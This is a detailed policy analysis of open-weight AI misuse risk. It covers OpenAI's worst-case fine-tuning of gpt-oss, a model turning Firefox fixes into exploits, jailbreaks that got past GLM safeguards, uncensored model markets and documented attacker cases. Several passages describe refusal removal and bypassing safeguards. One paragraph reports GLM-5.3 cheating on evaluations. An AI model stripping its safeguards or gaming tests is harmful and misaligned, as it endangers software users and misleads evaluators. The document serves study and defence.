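Muon allows a rough calculation. If Moonshot's 52% figure held for Kimi K2, training the model with AdamW would have taken 1/0.52, or 1.9 times as much compute. That means about 5.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP instead of 3.0 × 10²⁴, a serious expense for a mid-sized developer. But if better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability sixfold a year, the central estimate of Ho and colleagues, they make up for a factor of 1.9 in

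ln(1.9) / ln(6) ≈ 0.36 years,

or a bit over four months. At Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold a year, it takes about three and a half months. So losing one of the best-documented borrowed techniques might have set Moonshot back by about a season, or made it rent twice as many chips.

Even this estimate may be too high. *Towards Understanding the Power and Limits of the Muon Optimizer* (2026) found that Muon usually makes fast early progress and then slows down, so its advantage over AdamW depends on how, and for how long, a developer trains. The supporting experiments include a small model trained on Shakespeare, which is very different from Kimi K2, and I trust Moonshot's larger tests more. Still, a saving measured in one setting may not hold in another.

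However, savings multiply. Five independent techniques that each saved as much as Muon would together cut the compute needed by a factor of about 25, which is worth 1.8 years of progress at sixfold a year. Someone who wants to slow down a rival could reasonably worry about the published literature as a whole while accepting that no single paper matters much. But a country would have to keep nearly all of that literature secret to slow a rival by that much.

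Developers can also find substitutes. According to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*, Kimi K3 uses no position encoding because the fading in Kimi Delta Attention provides information about word order. Moonshot therefore needed neither rotary embedding nor YaRN, an American method for extending it to longer texts. A few years earlier, rotary embedding would probably have been on a list of techniques that no large open model could do without.

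Other people may also invent the same technique. Liu and colleagues mention that another group added weight decay to Muon at about the same time as Moonshot, and that two others were discussing the problem with update sizes. When several groups are this close to the same answer, one group's silence delays rivals only briefly. Moonshot's own research has also helped it at least as much as Muon has. The company reports in *Kimi K3* (2026) that changes to the model's design, training methods and data made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale up as K2, although one of those changes was Kimi Delta Attention, which derives partly from American work.

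It is harder to estimate how much a country would lose by keeping research secret, because frontier vendors rarely reveal which published methods they use. They read academic papers, so they would lose something. The loss to American universities is clearer, since they depend on published methods and have no internal research on the scale of OpenAI's.

Secrecy might also have kept Muon from becoming a good optimizer. The speedrun works because contestants can inspect the record-holder's code and try to beat it. According to varunneal, competitive testing of optimizer changes helped cut the record from 45 minutes to about 2.2. Jordan says "I only trust speedruns," preferring them to the usual academic evidence for new optimizers.

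Criminals benefit from Muon only through the finished weights of models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4, which cost less to produce because of it. Moonshot and DeepSeek are therefore the last organizations that could withhold anything before it reaches criminals, and neither is subject to American rules on what a university may publish.

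## What tests show attackers could do with open and small models

Attackers can retrain an open-weight model, so a test of the released version may understate what they could do with it. To find the upper limit, OpenAI's researchers tried to make gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as they could before the company published its weights in August 2025 (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*).

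### OpenAI's worst-case study

The researchers imagined an adversary who had machine-learning expertise and at least a million dollars for GPU time but couldn't train a comparable model from scratch. They first trained the model to stop refusing harmful requests, which barely affected its general ability, and then used reinforcement learning to improve its biology and hacking skills. OpenAI wanted to know whether the modified model would reach the level its safety policy calls High, which in biology means giving novices meaningful extra help with creating a known biological threat.

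The biology training was only partly successful. The retrained model beat OpenAI's o3 by one point on one in-house test and did worse on the others. OpenAI had already rated o3 below High capability. On tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, the retrained model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1. It couldn't match human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even after training aimed at that weakness.

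The model barely improved at hacking after training on 264 problems from hacking competitions. Its score on professional-level problems rose by less than the margin of error. In five simulated networks, neither the model nor o3 completed a single attack without hints. Most failures came from managing time badly, misusing tools and giving up too soon on approaches that were working, and had little to do with security knowledge. The other methods that OpenAI tried added at most four percentage points.

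This seems to conflict with the experiment in which $121 of training made a small model reliable at Linux privilege escalation. The results probably differ because privilege escalation is a narrower task. A little training can make a model reliable at one repetitive task, but a long intrusion takes planning and persistence, which more hacking practice didn't teach.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the model did not reach High in either field. OpenAI was judging its own product, but its comparison with rival open models probably overstates what gpt-oss added to them, because the researchers didn't retrain those models in the same way.

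Wallace and colleagues also warn against relying on marginal risk alone. If ten successive releases each raise scores on a dangerous skill by three points, each increase looks small, but the total is thirty points.

### A thousand dollars per Firefox release

The hacking results quickly became outdated. InfoQ (2026) reported in March that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had turned Firefox flaws into working exploits in only two cases despite hundreds of attempts, and only in a test version that lacked some of the browser's main protections. By October, an open-weight model could attack Firefox with its protections in place.

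Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) describe this test in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, a summary of a longer study by Epoch AI. The test concerns the patch gap, the time between a security fix's publication and its arrival on users' computers. Mozilla adds fixes to Firefox's public source code before it releases the version that contains them. According to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), Mozilla labels the fixes as ordinary improvements, so an attacker first has to work out which changes matter for security.

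The researchers gave Z.ai's GLM-5.3 a Firefox release, a few simple tools, the information that was public on the release date and up to 48 hours. Its task was to build a web page that would copy a file from the computer of anyone who opened it. GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six releases that were current between September 17 and October 26, 2026. Each attack cost about $1,000 at hosting companies' prices, and the fastest took 12 hours.

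That price covers only the attack itself. The researchers spent over $100,000 on all the Firefox work, including preliminary tests and a realistic offline environment. An attacker starting from nothing would pay more than $1,000, though perhaps much less than the researchers did.

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) offer a simple way to judge what such prices mean in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*. For a criminal who wants money,

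value = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of developing the exploit.

If a thief makes an average of $1 per victim, a $1,000 exploit breaks even after 1,000 victims, or one in every 200,000 of Firefox's 200 million users. A $100,000 exploit breaks even at one user in 2,000. This leaves out the cost of luring people to the page and using the stolen files, which Epoch's test didn't cover.

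The six successes are also weaker evidence than six independent ones would be. The published fixes alone weren't enough for GLM-5.3 to attack the most recent releases. It also needed an unpublished flaw, and according to KIberblick, it found the same one in every attempt. Epoch reported the flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159 on October 27, so later attacks of this kind should be harder. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome cost about $100,000 and failed. Ament and colleagues don't regard that as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since better prompts or a stronger open model might succeed.

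Keeping source code private may not protect software for long. In Anthropic's tests, its closed model Claude Mythos Preview built 8 exploits from 21 patches to the core of Windows, whose code is not public. These exploits gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. The model also built 8 working exploits from 18 Firefox patches. Epoch has not tested open-weight models on private code.

The Firefox result shows that users' security depends partly on how quickly software companies ship updates. If a fix becomes public just after a weekly release, users wait seven days for it. An attacker who needs two days to build an exploit then has five days to use it, and one who needs 12 hours has six and a half. Both also have however long people take to install the update. Ament and colleagues advise developers to keep fixes private until they are ready to ship, to release them sooner, and to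 avoid publishing several fixes at once if an attacker could combine the flaws. Keeping fixes private has a drawback for open-source projects, because fewer outsiders can check them.

Firefox and Chrome already update every week. Routers and phones are a bigger worry. KIberblick notes that their updates often take weeks or months to arrive.

Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai specifically trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by letting it practice in controlled environments. Z.ai also held back the weights for two weeks and gave selected security partners access first. The capability came from a mid-sized developer's deliberate investment, so a university would have done little to prevent it by publishing nothing about hacking.

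### Models that don't refuse

Neither the hosting companies nor Z.ai blocked Epoch's requests. The researchers had described the work as a security exercise but otherwise behaved like real attackers.

SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, tested whether the earlier GLM-5.2 would refuse offensive hacking tasks and dual-use biology tasks (biology with both beneficial and harmful uses). The model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, which relies on reporting by TechCrunch. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark on it.

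SaferAI estimated that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on hacking and biology. The hacking comparison with Opus is the least certain part of that estimate because the benchmark was unfinished, although AISI also found a gap of months. Unlike a capability score, a refusal count shows only whether the model will try to answer a dangerous question, since a wrong answer also counts as a failure to refuse.

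In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that simple techniques got past the newer model's safeguards too, in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic competes with the model's developer, Z.ai, and chose both the attacks and the models, so an independent comparison would be stronger evidence. The Next Web reports that the nonprofit Far.ai also found hundreds of ways around the safeguards of two closed models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

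A closed vendor can fix such a weakness for every user at once. CAISI points out that users who host an open-weight model themselves can circumvent its safeguards, however well those safeguards resist clever prompts. If GLM-5.2 had refused all of SaferAI's tasks, those refusals would have protected Z.ai's hosted service but would not have stopped a determined attacker who had the weights.

### Fraud and propaganda on old chips

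Criminals can write a fraudulent email with a model less capable than GLM-5.3. Puri, who measured how quickly useful models have been shrinking, also used a simulation to estimate how much hardware a criminal would need to repeat past campaigns with models of under 30 billion parameters. The simulation's scale is based on four real cases.

| Past case | Work to reproduce | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
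| Email fraud against the company Ubiquiti, 2015 | 2,500–25,000 emails of 100–500 tokens, and two images | 15–30 days |
| Bot network that posted about the Brexit referendum | 50,000–100,000 posts of 50–100 tokens | 15–30 days |
| DeepNude, a program that made fake nude images, 2019 | 75,000–150,000 images | 50–100 days |
| Phone fraud with a cloned voice | Transcribe 2–10 seconds of speech, write a reply of 10–30 tokens and speak it | 1–2 seconds |

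Puri split each campaign into four kinds of task: writing text, making images, turning speech into text and turning text into speech. Small models such as Microsoft's Phi-2, Mistral 7B and OpenAI's Whisper then performed these tasks on an Nvidia V100, a data-center chip from 2017, while a measuring program counted the operations and the data moved in and out of memory. Adding up the work and dividing by the time available gives the speed that the hardware must reach:

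required speed = (text + images + speech to text + text to speech) / time.

Because the exact email lengths and the best model for the job are unknown, Puri ran the calculation many times with values drawn at random from ranges like those in the table. Model size, for example, ranged from 2 billion to 30 billion parameters. Puri kept the middle 95% of the results, then multiplied the upper end by ten to allow for overlooked work, such as researching the victims or writing out long chains of reasoning. Puri also divided the lower end by ten because attackers might use more efficient software.

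Ten V100s exceeded the upper estimate for every campaign. Puri says that such a set would cost "mere thousands of dollars" on eBay.

A rough calculation shows why the requirement is so low. The largest version of the bot campaign needs 100,000 posts of 100 tokens, or 10 million tokens. At two operations per parameter for each token, a 30-billion-parameter model performs

2 × 30 × 10⁹ × 10⁷ = 6 × 10¹⁷ operations.

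One A100 running at 40% of its peak speed would finish the job in about 80 minutes. Chips often run much less efficiently when generating text, but even at a tenth of that speed the job would take about 13 hours, and the bots had at least two weeks.

The phone call is harder because the victim is waiting for an answer. A chip has to read all the model's parameters from memory to generate each token. A 30-billion-parameter model takes up 60 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, so generating 30 tokens a second would mean reading 1,800 gigabytes a second, about twice what a V100 can manage. The criminal could use a smaller model, quantize the larger one or divide it among several chips.

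Puri describes the DeepNude workload as lasting about a month, but the simulation samples periods of 50 to 100 days. A one-month period would raise the required speed by a factor of about three at most, well within the tenfold margin.

Puri acknowledges the more serious limitation, which is that nobody has fully proven that models under 30 billion parameters are good enough to carry out these campaigns. The simulation counts the work of writing an email, whether or not anyone would believe it. It also assumes the Ubiquiti attackers already have access to corporate email accounts, and it leaves out the 13,000 accounts the bot network used.

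The Ubiquiti fraudsters took over $46 million in 2015, before any of these models existed, so computing power evidently didn't limit campaigns of this size. Puri's result is good evidence that a shortage of chips won't prevent such campaigns, but it doesn't show how much more common or profitable they will become.

### How convincing small models are

Some experiments measure quality. Puri cites *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025), in which open models with as few as 7 billion parameters were about as persuasive as many larger ones. A model of that size fits on a laptop, so a propagandist may lose little persuasiveness by using one instead of a frontier model.

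Puri adds that the small models were more persuasive than "a human control group." That could mean a comparison with messages written by people or with people who read no message, and the second would be much easier to beat. The experiment also tested only single messages, so it can't show whether small models would do as well in a long conversation or whether anyone would read their posts on a crowded social network.

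Lightweight models also appear able to make convincing fake images and voices. In two other studies that Puri cites, people correctly identified such fakes only about 60% of the time, not much better than guessing. The evidence for phishing is less direct. In one experiment, Claude 3.5's targeted emails were as persuasive as those written by human experts, but Claude 3.5 is a closed model. Puri argues that several open models with under 32 billion parameters have since overtaken it in a popular ranking by users, but that ranking doesn't measure how persuasive their phishing emails are.

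Cheap models may help criminals at least as much with reading. Carlini and colleagues had models search half a million emails from the company Enron for passwords. Conventional software found slightly more than 300, and just under 70% of what it flagged was correct. A language model found over 600, and more than 95% of what it flagged was correct. The search cost $60 to $100 with the cheapest suitable models, compared with $1.50 for the conventional software, so the model was worth using if each password was worth more than about 40 cents.

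These were small commercial models, but the argument also applies to open models that an attacker downloads. Carlini and colleagues point out that a criminal can tolerate mistakes that a business can't. If the model is wrong in 10% of attempts, the criminal loses roughly 10% of the profit. A model with mediocre benchmark scores may therefore be good enough for fraud.

### Novices and defended networks

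None of these tests measured whether a beginner gets further with a model than without it. This matters most for the OpenAI study, because the company defines its High level in biology by how much a model helps novices, but tested only the model. A poor score is fairly good evidence that a model won't help a beginner much, but a good score is weaker evidence that it will, because a beginner may ask the wrong questions, miss errors or lack the laboratory skills to use a correct answer.

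To measure the gain itself, researchers would have to give one group of beginners the model along with the internet, give another group only the internet, and compare how many complete a harmless substitute for the dangerous task. Such trials need many people. If 5% succeed without the model and 10% with it, a standard calculation for an 80% chance of detecting the difference gives

n ≈ 7.84 × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90) / 0.05² ≈ 430

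people in each group. Running a benchmark on a model takes no volunteers at all.

The Firefox study comes closer to a real attack because it produced a working exploit and reported a price. Ament and colleagues designed it to mimic an unsophisticated hacker. But skilled researchers built the environment and chose the first instructions, so it is uncertain whether a beginner could have done the same.

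Tests on simulated networks also overstate what attackers could do on real ones. AISI's networks had no active defenders, and Wallace and colleagues say theirs were simpler than real company systems. They estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75% of the professional-level hacking problems. On a live network, that many attempts would put the attacker at risk of detection. If each attempt had a 1% chance of setting off an alarm, the chance of making all 367 unnoticed would be 0.99³⁶⁷, or about 2.5%.

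An attacker who is building a browser exploit can run Firefox privately and fail as often as the budget allows without anyone noticing. Open models are therefore likely to be useful for developing exploits before they can reliably break into a well-defended company.

Some models also cheat on tests, which can make them look more capable than they are. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security firm Irregular saw GLM-5.3 succeed at multistage attacks but break its instructions in separate evaluations. Another reason to give the Firefox result more weight than a benchmark score is that a stolen file is harder to fake than a correct answer.

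### What defenders gain

Defenders can use the same models to find flaws first, but the best-documented successes come from closed models. According to Fasano and colleagues, organizations with early access to Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Mozilla reports in *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) that AI analysis covered the browser's inner barriers far more thoroughly than fuzzing, the usual method, which feeds a program random input until it fails. A few months later, GLM-5.3 still found an unpublished flaw in Firefox, which either the earlier search had missed or Mozilla had introduced since.

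Open models are useful to defenders who can't get access to the best closed ones or don't want to send private code to another company. They also don't refuse requests, whereas the safeguards that kept SaferAI from finishing its benchmark on Opus 4.7 could also hinder a hospital's security team. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face, which hosts many open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach.

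GLM-5.2 is also competitive at finding flaws. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* describes how the security company Semgrep tested detection of a common website flaw that exposes other users' records. GLM-5.2 scored 39% on a measure that penalizes both missed flaws and false alarms, while two setups of Anthropic's Claude Code scored 37% and 28%. Semgrep's purpose-built system scored 53% to 61%, so good tools made more difference than whether the model was open or closed. An experienced security team may be better able to build such tools than a lone criminal, but a professional gang can build them too.

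Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos calls this overstated, because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can. Both may be right about different defenders. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) guesses that patching has accelerated, with more people and money going into it, but expects the rise in newly discovered vulnerabilities to take a long time to level off.

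Finding more flaws also leads to more fixes, but attackers can use each published fix to locate the flaw and target users who haven't installed it. Ament and colleagues don't claim to know whether attackers or defenders gain overall. Users of a browser that updates automatically every week have a reasonable chance of benefiting from the extra discoveries, while the owner of a router that gets updates twice a year could easily end up worse off.

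## Reported cases of adversaries using open models and published research

Attackers were using open models years before those models could break into a browser. The documented cases mostly involve routine tasks, such as writing emails, rewriting news stories and looking for badly protected servers. In nearly all of them, attackers used an open model from a large or mid-sized company.

### Chatbots sold to criminals

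The main exception, WormGPT, is also one of the earliest cases. In 2023, a 23-year-old Portuguese programmer began selling this chatbot, which lacked the usual restrictions, on a hacking forum for €500 to €5,000 a license. The programmer told Krebs on Security (2023) that it ran on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and that about 200 customers had paid for it. SlashNext, a security firm quoted by Security Affairs, also named GPT-J as the base model. EleutherAI, a volunteer research collective, had made GPT-J and released its weights.

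SlashNext asked WormGPT for an email pressing an employee to pay a fake invoice, and called the result "remarkably persuasive". This was a single email, which SlashNext did not compare with one written by a person, and Krebs names no victims. The seller said the product had "no difference from any other uncensored AI" except for its large dataset, so customers were paying for something close to GPT-J, a free download that takes up 3 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter. The seller later claimed to have blocked requests about ransomware and financial crime, while still advertising WormGPT on a second forum as a source of malware that antivirus programs would miss.

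Later services repackaged models from bigger companies. Cato Networks (2025) examined Nytheon AI, whose operators ran several open models through Ollama, a free program for running models on one's own machine. The largest had 18.4 billion parameters, was derived from Meta's Llama 3.2, and had "Uncensored" in its name. Sellers were still using the WormGPT name in 2025, and Greig, a reporter at The Record, quotes an expert who sees a growing market for ready-made ways around the safeguards of mainstream models, which let criminals get an unrestricted chatbot without using an open model.

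Adversaries would have no trouble finding an uncensored model. In 2026, the security vendor ThreatDown counted 6,644 models on Hugging Face that were labelled as not refusing requests. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) drew on 8,608 repositories of modified models. The two counts use different definitions, so they don't show a decline, and neither shows how many of the people downloading these models were criminals. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* also found that unmodified models complied with an average of 19.2% of unsafe requests, and modified ones with far more. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research that criminals increasingly run their services on uncensored models, but adds that such models are hard to pick out among the huge number online.

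In June 2026, about a week after Z.ai released GLM-5.2, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* reported that hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing how easy it was to bypass the model's restrictions. Some had gotten GLM-5.2 to explain how to do it. These were conversations rather than attacks. Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security, who described them to Axios, also said that many of the AI-written exploits and malware seen so far "just aren't that good". He thinks most criminals still lack the skill to use AI at the scale they would like.

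### Armies and intelligence services

ChatBIT is unusual because its developers named themselves. In a June 2024 paper, six Chinese researchers, some of them from institutes under the Chinese military's Academy of Military Science, described fine-tuning a 13-billion-parameter Llama model to process intelligence and answer military questions. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024) reports that the training data held 100,000 military dialogue records. That article and RSIS's *ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI* (2025) both identify the base model as Llama 2, but Pomfret and Pang date it to February 2023, when Meta released the first Llama, so the version is slightly uncertain.

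ChatBIT's makers are known, but its importance is in doubt. The researchers wrote that it beat some models that were roughly 90% as capable as ChatGPT-4, but they didn't define capability or say whether anyone had put ChatBIT into service. Joelle Pineau of Meta called its 100,000 training records "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens used to train other models, but this compares fine-tuning data with pretraining data. Stanford's Alpaca learned to follow instructions from 52,000 examples, so a small dataset doesn't prove that ChatBIT was useless. A better reason for doubt, reported by Fortune (2024), is that ChatBIT used a 13-billion-parameter Llama model that was far from the cutting edge by then.

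Meta's license prohibited military use, and the company told Reuters that the Chinese military had no authorization, but Meta had few ways to enforce the prohibition. Pomfret and Pang also found a paper by two researchers at a Chinese state aviation company who had used Llama 2 in work on electronic warfare.

A year later, malware used an open model to write its commands. On July 10, 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, identified emails to government authorities that carried a program it called LameHug. The program contained written descriptions of tasks, sent them to Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct through Hugging Face's service, and ran the commands that came back (The Hacker News, 2025). According to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of attackers' methods, these one-line Windows commands collected documents and information about the computer, and LameHug sent both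 to the attackers' servers.

A competent programmer could have written those commands in advance. The attackers may have left them out of the file so that security software wouldn't recognize them, though that is a guess. LameHug's weakness was that it depended on Hugging Face's service, since a 32-billion-parameter model would have been impractical to include in the malware.

CERT-UA linked the attack to APT28, a Russian state hacking group, with a "moderate level of confidence", according to Security Affairs' *LameHug*. The law firm Mishcon de Reya (2025), in *Russian "LameHug" malware uses GenAI to automate attacks*, noted that CERT-UA gave no rationale. MITRE's entry lists APT28 as a user without mentioning the uncertainty.

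CopyCop, a Russian network of fake news sites, provides the best evidence of an adversary running a model on its own servers. The model rewrites articles from real news outlets. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) counts more than 300 sites set up that year. The company judges that John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, "very likely" operates them with support from Russia's military intelligence service, the GRU, which reportedly helped pay for the servers.

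Recorded Future inferred which model Dougan used from several clues. One article included a chatbot's remark that its knowledge ended in January 2023. Dougan had spoken publicly about an uncensored version of Llama, and a television interview showed a script that restarts Ollama. Recorded Future named two uncensored models with 8 billion parameters as likely candidates, but it calls the base model Llama 3 in some places and Llama 3.1 in others, and gives a knowledge cutoff of March 2023, two months later than the one in the article. Dougan's use of some self-hosted Llama model is well supported, but the exact version is close to a guess.

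Running its own model freed CopyCop from the rules of American vendors and helped it publish in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili. It also led CopyCop to publish some articles that contained the model's requests for clearer instructions. Recorded Future suspects that removing a model's refusals makes it worse at following instructions. Of 35 sites aimed at Americans, only six had carried CopyCop's own stories or attracted any mention on social media. The stories that spread were mostly deepfakes and staged interviews promoted by influencers, while the rewritten news served mainly to make the sites look real.

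### DeepSeek in attacks on networks

In July 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a lone Chinese-speaking hacker in Zhuhai who had connected a DeepSeek model to Hermes Agent. Hermes Agent is a free program from Nous Research, a small American company, that lets a model use a computer and keep working on a task. The hacker sent it instructions through the messaging app Telegram.

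Unit 42 recovered one session from May 7. The agent looked for servers running a program with a known flaw, found 84, and identified one with a vulnerable version. The attack failed because of the server's settings. The agent then compared ten other families of software and chose one with about 25,000 exposed installations in China. It checked roughly 40 of these and found three vulnerable versions, but the pages it needed to attack required a login. A scan of more than 50 others also led to no successful attack.

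The same person stole data from three organizations and ran commands on 11 other systems, working by hand with conventional tools. Unit 42 argues that the AI agent's attacks failed narrowly, because weaker settings would have let them through. The same could be said of many failed break-ins, but the agent searched for targets, dropped a poor one and chose another without further recorded instructions.

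The AI's work is easily confused with the hacker's. Unit 42 attributes the data theft to the manual campaign, but the OECD's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026), an incident-database entry with an AI-written summary, credits the "AI-driven attacks" with enabling it. The hacker used DeepSeek's own online service instead of running the model privately, so DeepSeek could have seen the traffic.

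State-backed groups use DeepSeek too, according to the Taiwanese research firm TeamT5. *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*, a Bloomberg report republished by NDTV, describes three groups. One used DeepSeek to write exploit code, and another used it to collect 1,000 internet addresses and map a company's domains. A third used a Chinese model, "likely" DeepSeek, to attack a Taiwanese company's email system. TeamT5 has obtained scripts and logs, which are better evidence than forum posts, but it can't always identify the model.

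TeamT5 adds that state-affiliated groups have more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI. The article gives no counts, and the groups may have grown for other reasons. TeamT5 had not recorded a case involving Moonshot's stronger Kimi K3, and it thinks the model costs hackers too much to run. This is plausible because the model's weights would fill the memory of 44 gaming cards.

### PromptLock

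On August 27, 2025, the security company ESET announced the discovery of PromptLock, which it called "the first AI-powered ransomware" (ESET, 2025). ESET had found the program that month on VirusTotal, a site where people upload suspicious files for antivirus programs to check. PromptLock contained written instructions for gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of OpenAI's two open-weight models, which wrote the code to lock up a victim's files during the attack, whereas most ransomware carries that code already written.

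ESET knew only that someone in the United States had uploaded PromptLock. CyberScoop's *NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed ‘PromptLock’* reports that the uploader belonged to a team at New York University (NYU). The team had built the program to study a possible future threat, with funding from two federal agencies and New York State, and uploaded it during final testing. Nobody had clearly marked it as academic work, according to iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware*. NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* reports that ESET discovered its mistake two days after its announcement, but ESET dates its public correction to September 3, a week after the press release.

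ESET mistakenly presented PromptLock, a university experiment, as a new type of ransomware without knowing where it came from. Some coverage exaggerated the mistake. The press release already called PromptLock a proof of concept, and ESET said it had not seen the program in real attacks. ESET still calls PromptLock the first known AI-powered ransomware, which is true only if a laboratory prototype counts as ransomware.

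In *Ransomware 3.0*, Raz, Udeshi and colleagues (2025) tested their ransomware prototype on a personal computer, a company server and an industrial controller, and hid ten sensitive files among several hundred on each. The smaller gpt-oss model picked out 63% of the sensitive files and the larger one 69%. The larger model often refused to read out their contents. On the company server, the larger model completed that step in 10% of runs and the smaller model in all of them. Overall, the program succeeded in 65% of attempts to copy files to another machine, 85% of attempts to encrypt them and 95% of attempts to destroy them.

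The larger model ran on two Nvidia L40 GPUs, which many university groups and criminals could afford to rent. But the researchers started with a computer they had already infected, and the prototype didn't try to break in, gain extra privileges, evade security software, spread to other machines or negotiate a ransom. A gang would have needed to do most of that itself, and many gangs already had working ransomware.

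Publishing the NYU paper carried some risk because it showed criminals a design that, according to lead author Md Raz, none of the major antivirus products detected. The team therefore withheld scripts and other material. But the basic idea was already in use. In July, before the paper appeared, CERT-UA had reported LameHug, which also contained written instructions and got its commands from a model.

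PromptLock shows how little a file reveals about its author's intentions. ESET had the program itself, which is far more than most monitoring systems would have, and still couldn't tell whether a doctoral student or a criminal had written it. The OECD's database also includes the episode, under the title *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025). The entry correctly states that nobody had used the program maliciously, but a simple count of the database's entries will still include it.

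### Attackers who chose closed models

Many of the most damaging documented operations used models that attackers couldn't download. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a Russian-speaking espionage actor used Claude against more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. AI agents tested the actor's malware against security products and rebuilt it until the products no longer detected it. Anthropic's attribution is consistent with public reports linking the actor to the Russian group Midnight Blizzard.

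Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion group, also used Claude. After breaching a software provider, one of them took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens covering over 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In another case, an attacker used a stolen account key for about three weeks. The fact that open models are cheaper to run matters less to attackers who have stolen access to a better model.

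Attackers don't always need experience either. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a young man in Ethiopia who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to hack at least 14 companies. The research group OALABS obtained his working directory. His requests were often vague, and Claude supplied much of the missing expertise. He said he had permission to test the targets, and the models flagged only ten violations in more than 1,000 sessions. Uren thinks a locally run Qwen model could now do the same. That may be right for simple targets, but nobody reran the attacks with Qwen, and AISI found that open models trail further on long intrusions than on short tasks.

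North Korean operatives used Claude to create false identities, pass technical interviews and get remote jobs at technology companies, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Chinese groups also use American models. NDTV reports that one used Claude Code to move through a Taiwanese company's network, and that another, a ten-person startup selling hacking tools, asked ChatGPT how to decrypt a stolen message database. TeamT5's chief analyst says Western models are "highly sought-after" in China but take more effort to misuse. For example, OpenAI's systems had refused some of the Zhuhai hacker's requests and disabled an account the company believes was his before Unit 42 shared its findings.

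Evidence from criminal forums is similar. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026) found no discussion of new criminal markets or business models based on AI, apart from speculation about the news. The big change came in January 2026, when forum members began using Claude for coding in large numbers, as legitimate programmers did. Many announced a finished project and then complained that they couldn't make money from it. On forums for more serious coders, members looked down on AI-written code. None of this suggests that many criminals are building their own models, though skilled groups may not discuss their methods on forums.

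### Why the number of cases says little

Reports depend on who gets caught as well as on who uses what. If n attackers use a certain type of model, and each has a probability d of being discovered and written about, the expected number of published cases is

cases = n × d.

Suppose 100 attackers use closed models and 400 run open models on their own computers. A vendor monitoring its own servers might expose 30% of the first group, while investigators find only 2% of the second. With 30 closed-model cases and 8 open-model cases reported, closed models would look almost four times as popular as open ones when they were actually a quarter as popular. These rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Trends in reported cases can also mislead, because a vendor that doubles its detection rate will report twice as many cases even if misuse stays the same.

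The public cases are also unrepresentative. Anthropic says its examples are the most notable and novel ones rather than typical misuse. Open-model cases often come to light because somebody was careless or wanted attention. CopyCop published text containing its model's mistakes, WormGPT's seller advertised it, and the ChatBIT researchers wrote a paper. The Zhuhai hacker's agent exposed his entire home directory to the internet, which let Unit 42's researchers read what one of them, quoted in IT Brew, called the "LLM chat logs". A careful attacker running the same model on a private machine might have left no evidence for researchers to find.

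Lee (2026) argues in *Dark models* that AI is making Chinese cyberattacks harder to detect and punish. In the Zhuhai case, by contrast, the agent exposed its own operator. There is no way to know how many similar agents avoided this mistake. Investigators who study a victim's computers can avoid some of the bias in vendors' reports, but they may find only the finished code, with no sign of which model wrote it.

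### Whose work the attackers used

The table leaves out PromptLock, which wasn't hostile, and cases involving closed models.

| Case | Model and its maker | Where it ran | Known contribution from small developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| WormGPT, 2023 | GPT-J, EleutherAI | Seller's service | The model itself |
| ChatBIT, 2024 | Llama 13B, Meta | Not disclosed | None reported |
| Nytheon AI, 2025 | Several, including a Llama 3.2 derivative | Operators' own setup | Ollama |
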